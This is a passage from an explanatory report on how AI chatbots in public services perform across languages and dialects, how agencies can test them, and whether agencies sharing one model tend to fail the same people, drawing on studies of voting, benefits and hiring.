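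These omissions most affect people who need an exception. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits and only four of those explained the exception. These counts combine both languages, but Spanish speakers were more likely to get an answer that left out exceptions.

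De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the language gap mostly to omission, not to a lack of underlying knowledge. But their results suggest that the models may have searched less often in Spanish, and so may have left out some facts, such as a new deadline, because they lacked the information. Answers without citations, which probably involved no search, were complete a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the questions with disputed claims, one in six Spanish answers cited nothing, compared with about 3% of English ones. If the ordinary questions followed the same pattern, and searching would have made the uncited answers as good as the rest, missing searches could explain roughly half of the gap.

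The researchers asked each question only once and chose states where the rules had recently changed, so the 71% and 55% are not estimates for the whole country. They tested five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps. In October, after the test, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now draws on voting information compiled with state and local officials, across languages.

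The test included versions of Gemini and Grok, the two model families behind America.gov. In Spanish, Gemini's accuracy fell by more than 20 points and Grok's by 10. America.gov has its own instructions and sources, so its gap could be smaller or larger, and somebody should measure it.

### Scarce data or preference tuning?

Nobody has measured how much of the language gap comes from preference tuning and how much from scarce data. That would require testing one model in several languages, from its base version through each stage of tuning. Few studies do this, and most related work covers supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The evidence so far suggests that scarce data is the bigger problem for small languages, and that post-training can help or harm depending on which languages it includes and what it rewards.

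Some of the most relevant evidence shows that post-training can help. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) compared base and tuned models on finding an answer in a passage written in a different language from the question, which is close to what a benefits chatbot has to do. In base models, the internal representations of the same question in different languages drifted apart in the last layers. Post-training reduced this drift, which should narrow the performance gap between languages, but much of the drift remained in the 70-billion-parameter model.

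Post-training also improved answers in Basque. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared versions of a model family that its developers had adapted to the language. The base model got an average quality score of 2.98, or 3.99 when the prompt included example answers, and the tuned version got 4.57. These scores do not show whether Basque speakers would get answers as good as those English speakers get.

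Extra training may not be enough to bring small languages level with English. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) used it to narrow the gap with English on school mathematics. For one model, the gap shrank by up to a factor of four in languages with plenty of web text. Low-resource languages still lagged, which the paper attributes to the underlying model's weaker command of them. A smaller model got worse in Swahili after the training.

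Scarcity affects post-training data too. Dhaliwal and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning 220 times with different mixtures of languages, on mathematics and on writing commands for other software. Training only on English was usually not the best choice. Adding one other language improved results even in English, and low-resource languages gained most from wider mixtures. Languages absent from the training also improved, but those that were both low-resource and very different from the others gained little. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) likewise found that languages left out of the mixture improved but still trailed those included, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

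The clearest evidence that tuning can do harm comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*. They tested versions of Qwen3 on 70 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and checked whether the model wrote out its reasoning in the language of the question. The table shows averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian:

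| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct answer | Reasoning in the right language | Both, and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 28.6% |
| After SFT in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 60.2% |
| After SFT, then rewards for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| After SFT, then rewards for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 60.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model revert to English, because nothing in the reward favoured the user's language. The two rewards produced almost the same accuracy, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed the change. SFT lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but accuracy fell by a similar amount when Li and colleagues trained on English alone.

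This experiment didn't use raters' preferences, and it didn't include a base model for comparison, since the released Qwen3 had already been through post-training. A benefits service may also hide the reasoning and show only the final reply. But the result makes it more plausible that preference tuning on English answers could weaken behaviour the raters never saw. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a related problem in a model for English and eight Indian languages, which could score higher on benchmarks and still be worse at answering in the user's language.

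More Somali text, and more Somali examples in post-training, would probably improve the service in Somali more than removing preference tuning would. A general shortage of text is a weak explanation for the problems in Spanish. What post-training teaches a model to include or look up seems a more likely cause.

A direct experiment could settle much of this. Researchers can't produce ten times as much Somali text, but they could take a language with plenty of text, such as Polish, and train two small base models, one on all of the text and one on a tenth of it. They would give both models the same SFT, then make three versions of each: one with no preference tuning, one tuned on English comparisons, and one tuned on the same number of comparisons split between English and Polish, with Polish speakers rating the Polish answers. Every version would answer the same benefits questions in both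 languages, using the same passages of guidance.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for how many points lower accuracy is in Polish than in English:

| Polish training text | No preference tuning | English comparisons | English and Polish comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 28 | 31 | 25 |
| All | 12 | 13 | 10 |

Here, tuning on English comparisons widens the gap by three points when text is scarce, but by only one point when it is plentiful. Restoring the missing text narrows the gap by 18 points. Because the effect of tuning depends on how much text is available, no single percentage split between tuning and missing text would hold for every language.

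The researchers should also publish the accuracy figures behind each gap. If tuning raised English accuracy from 60% to 80% and Polish accuracy from 40% to 55%, the gap would grow from 20 points to 25, but Polish speakers would be better off.

### Dialects

Someone may write in a nonstandard form of a language the service supports. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested ten models on seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (EMNLP 2025). They made standard German versions of 350 Wikipedia articles written in dialect, and a native speaker checked them. The models then saw passages by two writers, one in dialect and one in standard German, and had to match adjectives to the writers or make decisions about them, such as which should apply for a job as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist.

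A bias score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype, and 0 means no bias either way. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the job decisions, so it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Telling a model that someone wrote in dialect generally produced more bias than showing it the dialect text.

The researchers also checked whether the models were reacting to dialect as if it were full of typing errors. They randomly altered about half the words in the standard texts and repeated the adjective test. The dialect texts still produced more bias for every trait except friendliness.

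These are strong results about stereotypes, but they do not show that a Bavarian speaker will be told the wrong benefit rule. The models had to choose between two people, which a benefits chatbot seldom does. The study is more relevant to an agency that uses a model to rank applicants or summarise their letters. All the models had been through post-training, so the results don't show whether tuning increased or reduced the bias. Burke (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* that Holtermann thinks developers can use tuning to reduce it.

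Burke also describes how Derby City Council's AI assistant struggled with a radio presenter's Derbyshire dialect, including words such as "mardy" and "duck", when she called it on air in July 2025. In another study, Amazon's shopping assistant gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing in African American English, and typing errors could make the answers worse.

An agency can test whether its service handles dialect poorly by asking the same benefits question in standard language, in dialect, and in standard language with typing errors. If only the dialect version gets a wrong answer, the agency can rule out poor handling of errors in general as the cause. For a phone service, the agency also needs recordings of real speakers, because the speech recognition may fail before the model receives any text.

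### When the language is right but the assumptions are wrong

A reply in perfect Somali can still be based on the assumption that a child lives with one or both parents. If the child lives with a grandmother, the reply may direct the grandmother to the wrong scheme. It may also tell her to enter a "family name", although Somali names traditionally consist of a person's own name followed by their father's and grandfather's.

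Amol and Wanzare found such assumptions in Kenya's online services, which are designed as if every user owned a smartphone. A tax support officer told them that people had filed "nil" returns when they should have claimed an exemption. She blamed a lack of simple educational material, so accurately translating the existing forms into Swahili might not have prevented the mistake.

Testers can separate language from cultural fit by varying each on its own. For example, they could ask about a child living with parents and a child living with a grandmother, in both English and Somali. If the service gets the grandmother's case wrong in both languages, the problem is how it handles her household. If it gets the parents' case right in both languages but the grandmother's right only in English, the problem is the combination of language and household. Beibitkhan's test included 20 questions about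 Kazakh and Mongolian culture, but the published scores combine them with the other 30, so readers cannot use the scores to separate language from cultural fit.

### A test an agency can run

The agency first has to choose which languages to test. Its chatbot's logs are a poor guide because people may give up on a service that works badly in their language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having a low-resource main language is associated with a share of AI users about 20% lower than expected, after adjusting for a country's income, internet access, electricity and age. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%, and other differences between countries could still explain some of the shortfall. Requests for interpreters and data on the languages people speak at home are a better guide to who needs the service.

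Native speakers should write some of the questions from scratch. Translated questions tend to keep the official vocabulary and tidy structure of the original, while a real user may mix Somali with English terms such as "Universal Credit". Spelling can also vary widely. Mbaye and colleagues note that generations of Senegalese people went to school only in French, so few people follow the official spelling rules of their own languages, and some write Wolof in an Arabic-based script.

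The agency should use both questions translated from English and questions written by native speakers, because the two kinds can give different results. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, scores on the translated part of a benchmark family moved in the opposite direction from scores on its "grounded" part. The tester can also translate the native speakers' questions into English, so that every question exists in both languages with the same facts and correct answer.

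Different people should score correctness and fluency. A bilingual benefits expert checks each reply against a list of required facts, including exceptions and deadlines. Other native speakers, who haven't seen the correct answers, judge whether the reply reads naturally and makes clear what to do next. The tester should record separately whether the reply is in the right language. The tester should also check whether the model follows requests for a particular language, because someone may write in Somali but want the reply in English to show an adviser. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one fine-tuned model was asked to use English 1,000 times and never did.

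Suppose 200 such pairs of questions produce these invented results:

| | Somali reply correct | Somali reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **English reply correct** | 140 | 34 |
| **English reply wrong** | 10 | 16 |

The service answered 87% of the questions correctly in English and 75% in Somali, a gap of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 18). It got 16 questions wrong in both languages, and those errors probably have little to do with Somali. The 34 questions it got wrong only in Somali are the ones to investigate, although a few of those errors may be due to chance and disappear on a second attempt.

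For each of those 34, the tester can have a person translate the Somali question into English and then submit the translation. If the answer becomes correct, the service probably misinterpreted the Somali or failed to match it to the guidance. Submitting the original Somali question with the right passage helps show which of these happened. If the service translates its replies, the tester should also check the English draft. If the draft is correct but the Somali version is wrong, the final translation failed.

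### New Jersey's bilingual chatbot

The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026) describes a prototype chatbot that answers questions in English and Spanish about SNAP, the federal programme that helps low-income households buy food. The prototype draws its answers from official documents, and the researchers tested it for accuracy, readability and parity between the two languages. They also interviewed people in the state about which languages and functions a chatbot needs, and when it should pass someone to a member of staff.

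The project began with an audit of 56 state and territory SNAP websites. Only 11 had a chatbot, and four of those worked in Spanish, the lab reported in *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024). Some handled both languages equally well. Others could not tell a "when" question from a "how" question in Spanish, or replied with links to pages in English. One Spanish chatbot didn't recognise the word "SNAP". The researchers want developers to give languages balanced support in training and testing, according to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information's account of the published study.

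A chatbot that quotes official guidance correctly in both English and Spanish will still give Spanish speakers worse answers if the Spanish guidance is shorter or older. Instead of relying on automated translation, New Jersey's unemployment insurance team decided that its service should be "naturally bilingual", according to Government Technology. This means more work whenever a rule changes, but it gives Spanish-speaking staff a chance to catch confusing terms.

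Equal accuracy across languages is also a weak target on its own, because a chatbot that is right 60% of the time in both languages would meet it. The state should set a minimum accuracy for each language as well as a maximum gap between languages, and apply both limits to questions about unusual households.

Two languages are a sensible start for a prototype, but New Jersey's language access law requires agencies to translate vital documents into seven. The *Language Access Progress Report 2025* (2025) lists them as Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Chinese, Haitian Creole, Korean and Gujarati. A good score in Spanish is weak evidence of how well the same model would do in Haitian Creole or Gujarati. If the state adds those languages, it will need native speakers to write and check test questions in each. Until the chatbot passes in a language, it should offer speakers of that language an interpreter.

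## Measuring whether agencies with the same model fail the same people

A carer asks the benefits agency, the tax office and her council for help, and all three chatbots give her a wrong answer. To find out whether this happens unusually often, a tester has to compare the number of people all three fail with the number expected by chance.

### The homogenization ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a way to measure systemic failure, where every agency a person deals with fails them. Their homogenization ratio divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the agencies erred independently, which is the product of their failure rates:

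homogenization ratio = share of people whom every agency fails / (failure rate of agency 1 × failure rate of agency 2 × ...)

In the earlier example, three agencies each fail 10% of people. Independence predicts that all three will fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the ratio shows how far the real figure departs from that:

| How the errors fall | People failed by all three, out of 10,000 | Homogenization ratio |
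|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1 |
| Partly on the same people | 150 | 15 |
| Entirely on the same people | 1,000 | 100 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that the agencies tended to fail different people.

The ratio can mislead on its own, because its highest possible value rises as the error rate falls. If agencies that share all their errors cut their error rate from 10% to 1%, the number of people failed by every agency drops from 1,000 to 100, but the ratio rises from 100 to 10,000. Testers should therefore publish both figures.

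Comparing agencies two at a time does not show how many people all of them fail. If three agencies each fail 10% of people, and any two of them both fail 4%, the share failed by all three could be anything from zero to 4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the general point that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a larger set of models fails together.

The test also needs a large sample, because systemic failures are rare. If failures were independent, we would expect all three agencies to fail the same person only once in a sample of 1,000. If all three fail the same 15 people, the ratio is 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 25. If they all fail the same three people in a sample of 200, the ratio is again 15, but the interval runs from about 3 to 44.

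### Hard cases can look like a shared model

A high ratio does not prove that a shared model is to blame. Suppose three agencies use three unrelated models, and 5% of people have complicated cases that each model gets wrong 60% of the time. The models get everyone else wrong about 7.4% of the time, so each agency's overall error rate is still 10%. Within each group, the errors are independent. The share of people failed by all three is then

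0.05 × 0.6³ + 0.95 × 0.074³ = 1.1%

The ratio is 11, even though the agencies share only the people they serve. Those people still need help, but switching one agency to another model of the same quality would not help them.

Language can have the same effect. In the previous section's invented test of a Somali service, 25% of the Somali replies were wrong, compared with 13% of the English ones. If three agencies had those error rates and erred independently, about 1.6% of Somali speakers and 0.2% of English speakers would get wrong answers from all three. Each agency would be wrong about twice as often in Somali, but Somali speakers would be about seven times as likely to get no right answer.

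If the tester knows which cases are hard, they can calculate the expected rate separately for each group. In the example above, that gives 1.1%, which matches the observed rate, so a shared model isn't needed to explain it. Bommasani and colleagues use a similar calculation for a group version of their ratio, which needs only each group's failure rate at each agency and no records linked by person. But the group version can miss many of the failures that fall on the same people. In their experiments with US census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed near 1 while the ratio for individuals was higher, so race did not distinguish many of the people who were failed everywhere.

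A more direct solution is to compare agencies that share a model with agencies that use different models of similar accuracy. If all the agencies in the first group fail the same 4% of people, and all those in the second fail the same 1.1%, sharing the model adds about 2.9 percentage points. Without the second figure, a tester would compare 4% with the 0.1% expected if the agencies' failures were independent, and would attribute nearly all of the 4% to the shared model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and this comparison could answer that for a particular set of agencies.

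### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Two agencies can use the same model with different instructions, or two models trained on largely the same text. Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with components in common will tend to fail the same people. They tested it on small classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained classifiers for different tasks on the same dataset. With the census data, for example, one classifier predicted whether a person had a job and another whether they had health insurance. This resembles public services, where agencies ask different questions about the same person. The researchers compared classifiers that all learned from the same people's records with classifiers that each learned from a separate random sample. Sharing the records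 usually raised the homogenization ratio, though not in every run. Error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some on top of CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. The classifiers built from scratch had the higher ratio, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so.

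The ratio was also higher when developers left the shared model, CLIP, unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole model. Tests with RoBERTa, an early language model, suggested the same pattern, but they could compare only groups, not individuals, because the texts came from unrelated sources.

An agency that gives a commercial model its own instructions and documents also leaves the model unchanged. By analogy, two agencies that do this might share more failures than two that each retrain the model. The analogy is loose because these classifiers were far simpler than a chatbot, but agencies should not assume that their errors will differ just because their instructions do.

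### Three million job applicants and one vendor

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 3.4 million applicants who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants.

Pymetrics screened applicants with classifiers, not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A classifier then compared each applicant's play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job and either recommended the applicant or did not. The researchers count a missing recommendation as a rejection because a recruiter was unlikely to look at the application. On average, the classifiers rejected 41.8% of applications.

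Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got four rejections. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others. The researchers' baseline uses each position's rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere was significantly higher than that baseline regardless of how many positions they had applied to.

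Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) got ten rejections. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.6% to 6.1%. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who apply to a tenth position probably include a disproportionate number of people the classifiers had already rejected.

A simulation avoids that problem. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its classifiers. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then limited each applicant to classifiers they might plausibly have faced, based on where people with overlapping applications had applied. Applicants had to send 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the classifiers had decided independently. But 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, so the figure of 25 depends on very few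 applicants.

Some of the overlap came from shared information about the applicant. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. The plan for America.gov to send one uploaded certificate to every agency carries a similar risk, even if each agency uses a different model to read it.

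Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of systemic rejection there was close to what independent decisions would produce, so the researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. However, the economists designed their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. With few weak applicants, the experiment would produce few people whom every employer had good reason to reject, so some of the excess at pymetrics may reflect the hard-case problem.

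The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell which rejections were mistakes. A benefits test has an advantage because a specialist can usually establish the right answer.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different developers often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong answers to choose from, random picks would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

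Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for shared developers. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An agency that used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing, so agencies have reason to compare suppliers' errors directly rather than assume that different brands are different models.

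The 33% baseline is probably too low, because it is based on every wrong answer being equally likely. Suppose one wrong answer accounts for 75% of all errors and the other two account for 12.5% each. Two models that err independently will then pick the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the observed average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right and that some questions are harder than others.

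The 60% figure is also not a rate of systemic failure, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two agencies that give a carer different wrong answers have both failed her. Matching wrong answers do extra harm, though, because checking one service against the other won't reveal the error.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring systemic failure in a simulation of hiring. Language models ranked 60 real résumés for the same job at up to 20 firms, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power 20, or about 0.3%. If all 20 had used one model, they would have picked the same quarter and excluded the other 75%. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer people than using a single model would have, but far more than random choice would have.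 The researchers note that some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used multiple-choice questions from the same two sources but accounted for question difficulty. They did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. After this adjustment, the correlations between models' errors shrank substantially, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative. Much of the apparent monoculture could therefore have come from models missing the same difficult questions.

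But this correction can hide a real monoculture. The method counts a question as difficult if many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them seemed to be little more than noise, but it grew as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

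They concluded that some monoculture is real in the larger and more varied set of models, where the models clustered by developer rather than by subject. They could not settle the question for the other set. They advise testers to justify their choice of baseline, include varied models and check whether the conclusion holds under a different baseline. An agency could also judge difficulty without the models, for instance by giving the same cases to trained caseworkers and counting how many they get wrong.

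Some ways of measuring error automatically produce a correlation between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, where error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). With this measure, two models that had no information about the outcomes and answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors.

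### Newer models and the effect of tuning

Agencies that buy models from different leading companies may not get very different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on picking the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The test included Claude, Gemini and Grok, the three model families behind GOV.UK Chat and America.gov. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The experiment does not show why, and judging answers is a different task from explaining benefit rules.

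A lower correlation may also do little to help the people affected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing open-weight models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

How often every model fails at once varies a lot by subject. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 17 models failed the same 5.2% of a mathematics test, but the 52 models given 130 graduate-level science questions never all missed the same one. Neither result is a good guide to how often models fail together on childcare rules, so agencies need to test them on their own questions. When every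 model disagrees with the answer key, the tester should also check the key.

These comparisons don't show whether tuning makes models fail the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closest, testing ten open models in both base and post-trained versions. The study gave each model a job advertisement and two invented applicants and asked which to interview. It counts an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants by this measure, and the post-trained versions excluded 17.3%. If each model had independently turned down half the applicants, the rate would have been about 1%.

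Most of the increase seems to come from better judgement. Post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience, so they agreed more often about who was the stronger applicant. Once the researchers averaged out differences in race, gender and age, the correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38 after post-training. The correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

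Older applicants still did worse. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. In eight of the ten model families, post-training made the model less favourable to older people. In Olmo 3, the additional age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, but removing that stage would be a poor solution because it also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications.

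These exclusions differ from wrong answers about benefits because one of the two applicants always had to lose. If post-training makes models agree more on benefits questions, systemic failure could become less common because they all give the right rule, or more common because they all leave out the same exception. Testers could find out which happens by giving matched questions about carers to the base and post-trained versions of several open models, then counting the cases that every model in each group gets wrong.

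### How concentrated government use is

In the United States, a few companies have deals that cover much of the federal government. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a purchasing programme called OneGov in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GSA, the federal purchasing agency, launched the programme in April 2025. In July, the White House budget office told agencies to do more of their buying through GSA. By August, GSA had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use. The Defense Department also signed agreements in July with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each.

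These deals show which models agencies could easily buy in 2025, but not which ones they use to answer the public or how much they use each one. A count of suppliers is a weak measure of monoculture because ten agencies with access to three companies' models might all use the same model, or each might use several. GAO examined 13 purchases in detail, but it chose them for variety and warns against generalizing from them.

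Federal inventories of AI uses should help identify shared models, but they have gaps. GAO had to ask officials whether entries were categorized correctly, and one agency's leaders told it about a recent project missing from the public inventory. The Defense Department's list of more than 200 AI activities is classified. Agencies can also get models as part of other products, as when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. To reveal shared models, an inventory would have to name the model and version behind each service, including services that come with other software.

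Agencies' reliance on the same vendor is easier to see in recruitment. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 report that eight of the ten largest federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one company, HireVue.

GOV.UK Chat and America.gov each answer questions on behalf of many public bodies, which creates a dependence that a list of agencies' models would not show. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly tells a carer that her husband's benefit makes no difference, she may give up on several kinds of help, even if the bodies responsible for them use no AI. The homogenization ratio would not count this properly if the tester counted her conversation as one failure by one service, so the tester should list each entitlement she asked about and record whether each answer was right.

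### The data a test of public agencies would need

None of the studies above followed the same people across public agencies, so they leave open how common systemic failure is in public services. To measure it from real use, researchers would need a record of each contact with:

- a code that links the same person's contacts across agencies without revealing who they are
- the circumstances that affect the right answer, and the language the person used
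- the service's reply and the date
- the model and version, and the operator's instructions to it
- the correct answer, from a specialist who does not know which model wrote the reply

Bommasani and colleagues warn that privacy rules could make this kind of linking difficult or impossible. Even full records could give a biased sample, because someone who gets the right answer from the first agency may have no reason to contact a second. People who contacted three agencies may therefore include too many who got a wrong answer from the first. The researchers should also calculate the expected rate from the agencies each person contacted, as the hiring study did with positions.

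Testing with invented people avoids most of these problems. A tester could write 1,000 detailed cases based on the kinds of people the agencies serve, with questions for the benefits agency, the tax office and the council. Each agency would run its service on each of the same three models in turn, keeping its own documents and instructions. The tester could then calculate how many people all three agencies would fail if they shared one model, and how many all three would fail if each used a different one. The tester would average over every way of assigning the models, so that each model serves each agency equally often in both arrangements and differences in the models' average accuracy cannot produce the result.

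With error rates of about 10%, the results might look like this (the last two rows are invented):

| Arrangement | People failed by all three, out of 1,000 | Homogenization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, by calculation | 1 | 1 |
| Three different models | 22 | 22 |
| One shared model | 37 | 37 |

Here, 15 of the 37 people get three wrong answers because the agencies share a model. The other 22 would get three wrong answers even from different models, perhaps because their cases are hard, the guidance is unclear or the models learned from similar text. Giving the same cases to caseworkers would help identify the hard ones.

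Invented people will not phrase their questions exactly as real people do, and the tester may not think of every unusual circumstance. Agencies could reduce both problems by asking a few hundred volunteers to put their own questions to all three services and agree to have the answers linked. That sample would be too small to give a precise ratio, but it would show whether the invented cases had missed a common kind of failure.

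## Deciding when a shared model is harmful

Agencies that share a model may fail the same people, but that alone is not enough to decide whether they should stop sharing it. When a service with a fixed number of places turns one person away, someone else gets the place, whereas no other claimant gains when an agency wrongly refuses a carer a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies. Most of the debate about monoculture concerns hiring, where the number of places is fixed, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to benefits.

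### The case against sharing

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) makes the main moral argument. It finds nothing wrong in principle with one employer using an arbitrary test. A manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is probably hurting her own business, but she has no duty to applicants to run it well. The moral problem begins when many employers use the same test, because the people it misjudges are then shut out of a whole area of life, and that needs a justification an arbitrary test can't provide.

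They don't defend that last step at length, but point out that such exclusion is objectionable under many moral theories, including those focused on freedom and those focused on the worst off. The concern grows as more employers use the test, and further if one algorithm affects several areas of life, such as jobs, loans and insurance.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) calls a decision that controls access to opportunities a bottleneck. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on how strictly it controls access. By this standard, GOV.UK Chat affects many people but has little control over access, since someone it misinforms can still apply. The same model would be a much more severe bottleneck if agencies used it to reject claims.

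Sharing can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even when the shared ranking is more accurate than each firm's own. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, whose work is worth 3, 2 and 1. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

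The lists contain mistakes. In the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a list less likely by a factor of φ:

probability of a list = constant × φ^(−number of pairs in the wrong order)

With φ = 2, a firm gets the order exactly right 38% of the time and exactly backwards 5% of the time. A higher φ means a more accurate list. Working through every combination gives these results:

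| Lists the firms use | Best applicant gets no job | Middle applicant gets no job | Weakest applicant gets no job | Average total value hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, φ = 2 | 11.6% | 28.6% | 59.9% | 4.483 |
| Shared, φ = 2 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 4.429 |
| Shared, φ = 2.2 | 12.4% | 27.4% | 60.2% | 4.478 |

If a shared list puts the best applicant last, neither firm hires her. With separate lists, she misses out only if both firms misjudge her, which happens less often. The shared list is more accurate, which offsets most of this disadvantage but not all of it.

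Both firms would still choose the more accurate shared list. When a firm's rival uses the shared list, the firm hires someone worth 2.239 on average if it does the same, and 2.227 if it keeps its own list. The shared list is also the better choice when the rival keeps its own. Yet if both firms had kept their own lists, each would have hired someone worth 2.241 on average.

The loss here is only about 0.1%, and the losses in the paper are mostly small too. In one case with three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case with two firms the total falls by about 4%. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, sharing an equally accurate list makes no difference. A shared list also beats separate ones if it is accurate enough. The paper's result is a good reason not to judge a shared model by its accuracy at one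 agency, but it doesn't show that sharing usually makes decisions worse.

### The same number of jobs

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan later wrote with the philosopher Brian Hedden, answers the critics, including Raghavan himself. The table above illustrates their main point. Every row leaves exactly one person without a job, because two firms with one vacancy each will hire two of the three applicants whatever lists they use. Even with a shared list, an applicant rejected by one firm can be hired by the other, because the runner-up moves to the top once the first firm has hired the leader.

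They check this with lists in random order. A shared list of three people has six possible orders, and any given person comes last in two of them. Two separate lists have 36 possible combinations, and the same person misses out on both in 12. The chance is one in three either way.

Sharing does change who misses out, which would be worrying if it were always the same group. Using 90 different algorithms instead of one may not protect a group, even if one algorithm is far more likely to be biased against it than 90 algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out without coming last on every list. If 90 firms each put a different person first, someone who came second on all 90 lists would get nothing.

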